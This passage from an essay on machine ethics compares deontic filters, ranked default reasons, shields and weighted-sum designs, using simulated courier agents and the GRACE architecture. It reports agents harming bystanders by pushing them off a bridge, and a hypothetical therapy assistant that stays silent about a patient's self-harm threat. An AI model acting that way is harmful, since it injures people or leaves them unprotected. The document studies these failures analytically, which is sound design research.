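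Horty's ranked reasons can fail with only two rules. Suppose a guest has a reason to go to a party, but his going would start a quarrel, which would be a stronger reason not to go. The first rule is "go" and the second, stronger rule is "if you go, don't go". A proper scenario has to equal its own binding rules, and none of the four possible scenarios does:

| Scenario | What happens to the rules | Binding rules |
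|---|---|---|
| No rules | The first is triggered and undefeated, and the second is not triggered | First |
| First rule | The second is triggered and defeats the first, but is itself conflicted | None |
| Second rule | The first is conflicted, and the second is not triggered | None |
| Both rules | The conclusions contradict each other, so both rules are conflicted | None |

Without the ranking, the scenario containing only the first rule would be proper and the guest would go. Adding the ranking leaves no proper scenario, so the theory gives no answer, which is not the same as forbidding everything. The courier's program would have no scenario to pick and could not continue. On the disjunctive reading, the guest ought to do whatever every extension contains. Since there are no extensions, everything is trivially in all of them, so he ought to go and ought to stay at home, which is absurd.

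This cannot happen if there are finitely many rules and the facts alone determine which are triggered, as in the courier's case. Assuming that the facts are consistent, the following steps always produce a proper scenario:

1. Take all the triggered rules.
2. Remove every rule that a stronger triggered rule defeats.
3. Go through the remaining rules in any order, and keep each one whose conclusion is consistent with the facts and with the conclusions already kept.

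Every rule in the resulting set is triggered, undefeated and free of conflict, so it is binding. No other rule is binding, because step 2 removes only defeated rules and step 3 leaves out only conflicted ones.

The courier also always has a permitted move. If a set of triggered obligations has no first move in common, the program in *Acting for the Right Reasons* adds the fact that the courier cannot fulfil them all. The set is then conflicted and cannot form a proper scenario, so the obligations in a proper scenario always share at least one first move.

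But that move may be permitted for a bad reason. Suppose rescuing ranks above waiting, a bystander is on the bridge, and someone else is drowning out of reach. The program finds no move that begins a rescue, so it records that rescue is impossible. The rescue rule is still triggered, but it is now conflicted because its conclusion contradicts the facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the rule counts as defeating the waiting rule. The only proper scenario is therefore empty, and the courier may push the bystander into the river, even though this saves nobody.

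The designers do not discuss this case. Horty's amended definition of defeat avoids it by requiring the stronger rules to be consistent with the facts. A proper scenario still exists under that definition. The procedure finds one if it skips step 2 and, in step 3, considers each rule only after every rule stronger than it. Any rule left out then conflicts with rules kept earlier. None of those is weaker than the omitted rule, so it can't replace them and defeat a rule that was kept.

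### Steps that lead to a dead end

An agent that takes only permitted actions can still reach a state in which no action is permitted. Suppose the care robot uses one unit of energy per step, whether it moves or waits, and a rule forbids any step that would leave its battery empty away from the charging station. If the robot is one step from the station with a charge of 2, it may move another step away, because it will still have a charge of 1. It is then two steps from the station with enough energy for only one, so every possible next step breaks the rule.

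Engineers who work on safe reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error without entering unsafe states, have a remedy for this. They use a *shield*, which blocks dangerous moves. To avoid dead ends, a shield has to permit only moves after which the agent can continue to comply. It can find them by working backwards:

1. Start with all the states in which no ban is broken.
2. Remove every state in which no move is certain to lead to a state that is still in the set.
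3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

In the battery example, the first pass removes the states with a charge of 1 at a distance of 2 or more. The second removes those with a charge of 2 at a distance of 3 or more, and so on. In the remaining states, the charge is at least equal to the distance. When the robot is one unit from the station with a charge of 2, it may now wait or return, but may not move further away. If it starts in one of the remaining states, it always has a permitted move, because the procedure removes any state without one. The battery principle achieves much the same by mentioning the way back to the charging station, but a person had to foresee the dead end to write it.

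The courier's shield doesn't look this far ahead, so it detects a conflict between two rescues on opposite sides of the bridge only when the routes separate. This matters if the courier could have raised an alarm before it left the shore. To detect the conflict earlier, a designer could include in each state how long each person has left and treat a drowning as a breach. Working backwards would then show before the first move that the courier cannot save both. This method needs a deadline, because a duty to do something eventually is not breached in any particular state.

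A shield that requires certainty can also forbid too much. In the courier's world, people fall off the bridge at random, and at any time someone could fall in too far from the courier to be saved. If every drowning counts as a breach, every move carries some risk, so the procedure may remove every state and leave the courier with no permitted move from the start. A designer could accept a small probability of a breach, but would have to choose the limit.

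Another solution is to use the shield only for bans on the agent's own actions. Dargasz suggests using a shield to enforce the ban on pushing people off the bridge, and a network trained by reinforcement learning to handle the rescues. This division seems sensible because a shield can block every step onto an occupied square, while training can't guarantee a rescue when someone falls in too far away.

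When there are several agents, each may have a permitted option even though they cannot all take theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conflicts in which one person ought to do A and another ought to do B, and either can act but not both. Suppose two care robots each have just enough charge to reach the same charging station, which has room for one. A shield that checks each robot separately will let both set off. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the two robots as a single system, so that one turns back earlier.

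### What to do when the permitted set is empty

No shield can prevent every dilemma, because other people can create one without warning. The possible responses to a dilemma give different results for the robot that has promised to visit each of two patients at three o'clock. The two promises rank equally, and both rank above the ban on waking people, but the robot can now also stand still.

| Option | Promise to the first patient | Promise to the second patient | Ban on waking people | Violation list |
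|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the first patient | kept | broken | broken | (1, 1) |
| Visit the second patient | broken | kept | kept | (1, 0) |
| Stand still | broken | broken | kept | (2, 0) |

If the robot must satisfy every principle, all three options are forbidden. Stopping, which many machines do when something goes wrong, is the worst of them because it breaks both promises. In general, if no option is permitted and stopping is one of the options, stopping is forbidden too. It is a good response only when it is the least serious violation. That might be true for a factory robot with a person in its way, but almost any other action would be better for a robot beside a patient whose heart has stopped.

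Choosing at random among all three options gives the robot a one-in-three chance of standing still and the same chance of waking the sleeper for no reason. Random choice makes more sense when the violations are equally serious. If two people are drowning and the rescuer can save only one, a coin toss gives each an equal chance of being saved, while a fixed rule such as "always go left" leaves one of them with no chance.

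The robot can also drop the lowest rank and try again. If urgency ranks above the battery principle in room 1, dropping the battery principle correctly leaves answering as the only permitted option. But the promises conflict with each other, so dropping the ban on waking people doesn't help. The robot must also drop the promises, which leaves no principles, so it may stand still. Dropping ranks from the bottom always gives the same result as Speith's hard filter, because both keep as many ranks from the top as a single option can satisfy. Both therefore discard low-ranked principles that have nothing to do with the conflict.

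Visiting the second patient is the least serious violation, which keeps one promise and obeys the ban on waking people. A designer who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences can rule them out absolutely, but must then make sure the machine always has another option.

A robot with no permitted action can ask a human, who may be able to do more than choose among the forbidden options. A nurse might remove the dilemma by visiting the first patient herself or persuading one of the patients to wait. She might also say which promise matters more, so that the two are no longer tied. But the robot usually stands still while it waits for her reply, so asking also has consequences. The robot needs a time limit and something to do if nobody answers.

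It is probably best to ask while there is still time, then commit the least serious violation, choosing at random only between equally bad options. If the second patient's room is five minutes away and nobody has answered by five to three, the robot should set off.

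## Whether to filter before pursuing goals or to combine the two

Dilemmas are rare for most robots. Usually several options are permitted, and the robot still has to choose the one that best serves its task. For an agent that knows all the relevant facts, Baum and colleagues propose three steps:

1. *Filter.* Compute the permitted set, Perm(ω).
2. *Optimise.* Keep the permitted options with the highest expected utility.
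3. *Pick.* If more than one option is left, choose one of them at random.

In room 1, with urgency ranked first, the robot never compares the usefulness of its two options. It would stay with the patient even if recharging were worth 120,000 instead of 120.

### Constraints and excluded reasons

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes two ways rights can guide a choice. An agent can treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimise the total number of violations. It would then violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations by others. Or it can treat rights as *side constraints*, which rule out certain actions whatever they would achieve, and pursue its goals with the actions that remain.

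The filter works like a set of side constraints. It doesn't allow a robot to break the urgency principle once, by leaving room 1 to save more patients later, even if the robot would then break the principle less often overall.

Nozick defends side constraints by arguing that people are separate individuals and that nobody may use one person merely as a means to benefit others. This is a good reason to filter out actions that harm people. It is a weaker reason to make a duty to rescue absolute, because the patients who will need help later have the same kind of claim on the robot as the patient in room 1. Someone could accept Nozick's argument and still think the robot should recharge.

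Raz's exclusionary reasons, such as Colin's promise to consider only his son's interests, are also related to the filter, but they remove considerations rather than options. Suppose a hospital tells its robot to disregard the battery during emergencies. The robot could still leave the patient for another reason, such as a second emergency next door. A filter that permits only answering would keep it in the room. But if the filter permits two ways of helping the patient, the robot may choose one because it uses less energy, which the hospital's instruction would rule out.

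### Adding moral support to usefulness

When the facts are uncertain, Baum and colleagues abandon the sequence. Their program adds each option's moral support (the sum of probabilities times weights) to its expected utility, and chooses the option with the highest total:

support(φ) + EU(φ | θ).

Baum and colleagues' main argument is that a negligible moral difference should not exclude a far more useful option. Suppose one option has a moral support of 5.01 and an expected utility of 1, while another has a moral support of 5.00 and an expected utility of 100. A filter that keeps only the best-supported option discards the second because of a difference of 0.01. They find this odd, and think that a more elaborate filter might avoid it but a simple threshold would not.

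This is a good objection to filtering by a graded score. Once support depends on probabilities, two options will rarely have exactly the same score, so a filter that kept only the highest-scoring option would leave the robot's goals with almost no influence. The objection doesn't apply to the original filter, which only sorts options into permitted and forbidden.

Their second argument compares reasons to physical forces. Moral principles and practical goals both push the agent towards certain options, and forces combine by addition. They use the following figures to show that it matters whether the program adds or multiplies:

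| Option | Moral support | Expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 3 | 21 | 54 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The first option ranks higher by sum and the second by product. Baum and colleagues provisionally prefer the sum because a product penalises options that do much better on one scale than on the other.

The comparison with forces is misleading because physicists measure all forces in the same unit, but nothing fixes how much usefulness equals one point of moral support. Doubling every utility keeps the options in the same order of usefulness, but the sums become 24 and 30, so the second option now wins. Doubling doesn't change which option has the larger product. But adding 10 to every utility, which also preserves the order of usefulness, makes the products 234 and 200, so the first option wins. With either method, the designer must therefore decide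 how to measure usefulness against morality, and can't derive that decision from the ranking of principles.

The same problem affects the waiting request that has a 10 per cent chance of being an emergency. When only moral support counted, the choice depended on the ratio of the two principles' weights, but once usefulness is added, it also depends on their size. Suppose recharging is more useful than answering by 5 points. With weights of 10 and 1, recharging wins by 5.9 to 1.0. With weights of 1,000 and 100, answering wins by 100 to 95.

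Without hard guarantees, the only assurance is that at least one applicable principle permits the chosen option in at least one possible state. This assurance is weak, since a robot can satisfy it while leaving a patient who has a 90 per cent chance of needing resuscitation, provided that a low battery and a trivial task are also possible. Baum and colleagues therefore want the filter to override usefulness completely in dangerous uses, including automated trading, even if the machine must sometimes stop because it has no permitted option.

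### When the two methods agree

The dispute matters less if the moral ranking of options is complete and transitive. A *complete* ranking compares every pair of options, with ties allowed. In a *transitive* ranking, if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. With such a ranking, the filter keeps the options tied for first place, and the optimiser chooses the most useful of them. Every other option is either morally worse than the chosen one, or morally equal and no more useful, so the procedure is a lexicographic comparison with usefulness as the lowest rank.

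A filter that evaluates each option separately always meets this condition when it permits at least one option, because it sorts options into only two levels, with every permitted option above every forbidden one.

A weighted sum can reproduce the filter's result if there are finitely many options. Suppose moral scores are whole numbers and no two options differ in usefulness by more than 100 points. If the designer multiplies each moral score by 101 before adding usefulness, even the smallest moral difference outweighs any difference in usefulness. But the required multiplier depends on the options. Adding an option 500 points more useful than the others would make 101 too small, whereas a filter would need no adjustment.

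### How a partial ranking leads to cycles

Suppose a robot has to take blood samples to a laboratory. It should not wake patients, enter private rooms or interrupt staff, and the three principles are tied. It has three possible routes:

- Route a takes two minutes and goes through a sleeping ward and a private room.
- Route b takes three minutes and interrupts a staff meeting.
- Route c takes four minutes and goes through the sleeping ward only.

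The designer compares violations by inclusion. Route c is morally better than route a because it breaks one of the two principles that a breaks and no others. Route b breaks a different principle, so it is neither better nor worse than the other two. The robot removes any route that is morally worse than another available route and takes the fastest of the rest.

| Available routes | Left after the filter | Chosen |
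|---|---|---|
| a and b | a and b | a |
| b and c | b and c | b |
| a and c | c | c |
| a, b and c | b and c | b |

In pairwise choices, the robot takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. If routes open and close while it is under way, it could keep changing direction and never deliver the samples. The robot also takes a when c is closed but b when c is open, so route c affects the choice between the other two even though the robot doesn't take it.

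In *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2005) study this kind of two-stage procedure and give an example with the same structure. An arbitrator must choose among three divisions, a, b and c. Division c leaves nobody worse off than a does and somebody better off, so the arbitrator rules out a whenever c is available. Otherwise the arbitrator chooses the fairest division, and a is fairer than b, which is fairer than c. Manzini and Mariotti consider this an entirely reasonable way to decide, although it produces a cycle in which the arbitrator chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a.

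They also prove that an agent's choices fit some procedure of this kind exactly when they meet two conditions:

- If the agent chooses x from each of two sets, it also chooses x from the two sets combined.
- If the agent chooses x when only x and y are available, and also from a larger set that contains both, it does not choose y from any set in between.

An inspector could use these conditions to test a machine without seeing its program. Suppose a robot takes b when the only alternative is a, and also when the only alternative is c, but takes a when all three are available. This breaks the first condition, so the robot isn't using any fixed two-stage filter. Meeting both conditions doesn't show that a robot filters first, because an agent that maximises a sum without ties also meets them. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, the published version of this work by Manzini and Mariotti, extends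 the characterisation to three-stage procedures.

People's choices can also form cycles. In an experiment by Loomes and colleagues that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64 per cent of the participants showed at least one cycle among only three alternatives. This makes two-stage choice a plausible account of how people decide, but it is no reason to want cycles in a delivery robot's choices.

Counting violations removes the cycle in the route example. Route a has two violations and the others have one each, so the moral ranking is complete and the robot takes b whenever it can. The designer must then accept treating waking a ward and interrupting a meeting as equally bad.

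Letting the filter treat small moral differences as ties would answer the objection about negligible differences, but it can lead to cycles, as it did with violation lists. A sum never produces such a cycle, because it gives each option a single score. A designer who wants to ignore tiny moral differences must therefore either accept some inconsistent choices or weigh usefulness against morality.

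### Two agents in the bridge worlds

Dargasz compared the two approaches in simulated worlds like the courier's. Both agents had the courier's delivery task and its duties to rescue people and not to push them off the bridge. The first, smaller worlds were grids of 7 by 7 squares, and neither agent could see how long a drowning person had left.

The *reason-based agent* is the courier with its ranked default rules. It has separate neural networks for delivering packages, rescuing people and predicting which moves would push someone off the bridge. It learned from a simulated judge to rank rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge.

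The *multi-objective agent* has one network and maximises a weighted sum of rewards for delivery and moral behaviour. Dargasz set its moral weight with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which calculates the smallest weight at which the agent with the highest total reward also behaves as well as possible morally. This applies the idea of a sufficiently large multiplier to whole courses of action. From the usual starting position, a weight of 0.53 was enough. To cover every position, the weight had to be 3.56, because an agent one step from the delivery point must still turn back for a drowning person. (Dargasz reports training the agent with 3.45, which is slightly too low for the guarantee.)

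In 1,000 test runs, both agents always delivered the package. The reason-based agent made a rescue in all 631 runs in which someone ended up in the water, but it pushed people off the bridge in 44 runs, exactly those in which it detected a conflict between its duties. The multi-objective agent made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone was in the water and never pushed anyone. It waited where a person was about to fall, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall, so the difference between 631 and 874 does not reflect skill.

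The difference in pushing is more informative. A drowning person survived long enough for the agent to wait one step until the bridge was clear and still save them. The multi-objective agent learned to wait, but the reason-based agent followed its ranking and pushed the bystander.

Dargasz reasonably objects that the multi-objective agent had learned the timing of one artificial world, and that the same behaviour could be fatal elsewhere. Dargasz ran new tests of how the reason-based agent handles chance. Each run began with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the second person into the water.

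| Chance of drowning at each step | Runs with a rescue, out of 1,000 | Runs with a push, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 761 | 456 |
| 11 per cent | 719 | 458 |
| 30 per cent | 413 | 450 |

The agent acted on the same priority throughout. Dargasz counts this as an advantage when the risk rises from 10 to 11 per cent, because such a small change should not reverse a moral decision. But at 30 per cent, the agent pushed people more often than it completed a rescue. Dargasz accepts that an agent should in principle be able to take such probabilities into account.

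These experiments show that an agent can follow a strict ranking faithfully and still push someone unnecessarily. They are not evidence that the reason-based agent copes better with chance than the multi-objective agent, because they did not include the latter. The method for calculating the multi-objective agent's weight requires every action to have exactly one possible result.

### Adapting to a different world

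Separate parts are easier to replace. Dargasz trained both agents in one world, then moved either the place where people fell into the water or a person who permanently blocked one of two bridges.

| Change | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
|---|---|---|
| People fall in a different place, no retraining | 99 rescues; someone was in the water in 396 runs | 61 rescues; someone was in the water in 791 runs |
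| What needed retraining | The rescue network | The whole agent, with a new moral weight |
| The other bridge is blocked, no retraining | 1,000 deliveries, 438 pushes | 477 deliveries, 195 pushes |
| What needed retraining | The networks for bridge safety and delivery | The whole agent, with a new moral weight |

Neither agent adapted well without retraining. Both performed well again after retraining, but the reason-based agent needed less of it. In a larger world, with a 9-by-9 grid, three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent delivered every package and pushed people in 40 of 1,000 runs. The calculation of the multi-objective agent's weight did not finish within two hours, which is a serious practical limit on that method, though other ways of setting the weight might be faster.

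### Why the optimiser must know about the filter

One of Dargasz's experiments shows that adding a filter to an already trained agent can stop it from doing its job. The world had two bridges, and a person permanently blocked the left one, which was on the shortest route. The agent was trained to deliver packages without the filter, so it learned to cross the left bridge. When Dargasz switched the filter on, the agent kept trying to step onto that bridge, and the filter kept stopping it. In 1,000 runs from the usual start, the agent never delivered a package, though it also never pushed anyone.

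When the agent trained with the filter on, it learned to use the right bridge. It then delivered all 1,000 packages and still pushed nobody.

Filtering each move before choosing it is therefore not enough. The move towards the left bridge was permitted, but it looked useful only because the agent expected to make a forbidden move later. To choose well, the optimiser has to calculate expected utility assuming the filter will also apply to every later choice.

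Dargasz writes that Neufeld and colleagues had run into the same problem with their *normative supervisor* (2021, 2022), which checks a learning agent's actions against explicit norms. The supervisor can enforce norms on an agent that has learned only to pursue its task, but the agent may then keep following a plan it can no longer carry out.

### The case for separate modules

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue against training a single system to handle both morality and its task, because of what they call the *flattening problem*. If one neural network makes the whole decision, nobody can see which moral considerations it used, and people affected by the decision have no particular rule to dispute. Inspectors must check the entire system, and moral behaviour the network has learned only implicitly may fail in unfamiliar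 situations.

GRACE divides the work among three modules. A moral module uses ranked reasons to determine which kinds of action are permitted, a decision-making module chooses the most useful way to act within those limits, and a guard blocks any proposed action outside them. The decision-making module receives the moral verdict before it chooses, and can also receive the reasons. It can therefore plan around a prohibition, unlike the agent that kept trying to cross the blocked bridge.

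Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with a rule to protect private information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private and he has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. The assistant does nothing, because it can't send help without revealing where he is.

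A human adviser then tells the assistant it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy, so the assistant would report a similar message in future.

In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the rule about the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits either reporting the danger or respecting the request, and the decision-making module chooses between them. It may consider how likely the patient is to hurt himself, whether help would arrive in time, and which response better serves the assistant's task of providing therapy.

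The example is weak here because the module responsible for usefulness decides the hardest moral question in the conversation, whether to override a suicidal patient's wishes. If the module's goal were to keep patients using the service, it might stay silent to avoid upsetting him. The adviser could rank the two rules, but would have to notice that they were unranked before a patient was harmed. Whenever a moral ranking is incomplete, the agent's goals decide the questions it leaves open.

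The flattening argument is convincing for a single trained network, but less so for the sum that Baum and colleagues propose. Their program can report the probabilities and weights behind a decision, and it adds morality and usefulness together only in the last step, where both numbers are visible. Designers can therefore keep the reasoning open to inspection without a strict filter, although they would lose its guarantees.

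Jahn and colleagues have so far supported GRACE with worked cases and two proof-of-concept programs. They plan to measure how much the moral module reduces an agent's performance at its task and how well the module learns from real human advisers.

### Do people filter first?

People seem to do something similar. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, asked adults whether various events were possible. When participants had to answer quickly, they were more likely to say that immoral actions, and to a lesser extent irrational ones, were impossible. With time to reflect, people recognise that someone could steal or lie. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the basic effect in a preregistered study.

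*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a TheScienceBreaker article for general readers, suggests that this may be a useful shortcut. A person could do countless things at any moment, and most immoral ones would not solve the problem at hand, so ignoring them saves time. Someone who needs money by Friday might think of asking for an advance or borrowing from a friend without considering robbing the neighbours.

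A machine could save effort in the same way. The deontic filter needs a list of options before it can remove any, and for a robot that makes long plans, producing the list is much of the work. The robot would be quicker if it didn't generate plans that contain a forbidden step.

But these experiments give only limited support to a strict filter. People filter options on first impression and can reconsider the ones they ignored, which they may need to do if everything on their shortlist turns out badly. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research from several fields and concludes that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. People therefore seem to combine several kinds of value, not just moral value, when they draw up the shortlist, before they compare the options on it.

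### Acts beyond duty

Some acts are morally better than duty requires. Philosophers call them *supererogatory*. A nurse who stays for hours after her shift to comfort a frightened patient does something admirable, but she would have done nothing wrong by going home.

In a possible example from one of Dargasz's worlds, a person is in the water and can't get out alone, but is in no danger of drowning. The agent can take the shortest route to the person, or a slightly longer one that lets it deliver the package on the way. Both agents took the shortest route. Dargasz thinks this was morally best, but that the detour, which would have made the agents much more efficient, was probably permissible too.

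Baum and colleagues' formal principles would produce the same behaviour if they ranked the faster rescue higher. They permit only the options they rank highest, so whatever is morally best becomes a duty, and the nurse would have to stay.

A principle can instead set a minimum, such as reaching the person within 15 steps. If both routes meet it, both are permitted, and the optimiser takes the detour. The filter can therefore represent the freedom to do less than the best. But it treats the two routes as morally equal, so the agent will do more than its duty only if that suits its task or the final random choice selects it.

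The designer could replace the random choice between equally useful options with a moral one, so that the agent takes the morally better option. The agent would perform its task just as well, but the change matters only when there is an exact tie. Adding usefulness and moral merit together gives merit more influence, but the sum on its own doesn't separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. It can rank the direct route highest but cannot represent the detour as acceptable.

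The philosopher Joe Horton describes a harder case. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A bystander can do nothing, save one child or save both, and will lose both arms if he saves anyone. He may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. But if he is going to make it, he should save both children, because saving the second requires no further sacrifice. The option of saving both therefore makes saving only one impermissible, while doing nothing remains permitted.

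This moral ranking is partial, like the one for the three routes, and it can lead to the same cycle. Suppose the bystander is devoted to one child and hates the other. He personally values saving only the first child at 1, doing nothing at 0, and saving both at −12. If his only options are saving the first child and doing nothing, he saves the child. If he can also save both, the filter removes the option of saving only one. He prefers doing nothing to saving both, so both children die.

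Suppose a designer gives 10 points of moral credit for each child saved. The table compares the filter, the sum, and a combination of the two, which first removes the forbidden option and then adds the moral credit to the personal value of each remaining option.

| Option | Personal value | Moral credit | Sum | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one child | 1 | 10 | 11 | no |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
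| Save both children | −12 | 20 | 8 | yes |

With the filter alone, he does nothing. With the sum alone, he saves one child and leaves the other to die, although saving both would have required no greater physical sacrifice from him. With the combination, he saves both.

The combination looks best for acts beyond duty. It keeps the filter's guarantee that he will never save only one child when he could save both, and it gives him a moral reason to do more than the minimum. What he does still depends on the numbers. If saving both were worth −25 to him, its total would be −5, and he would do nothing.
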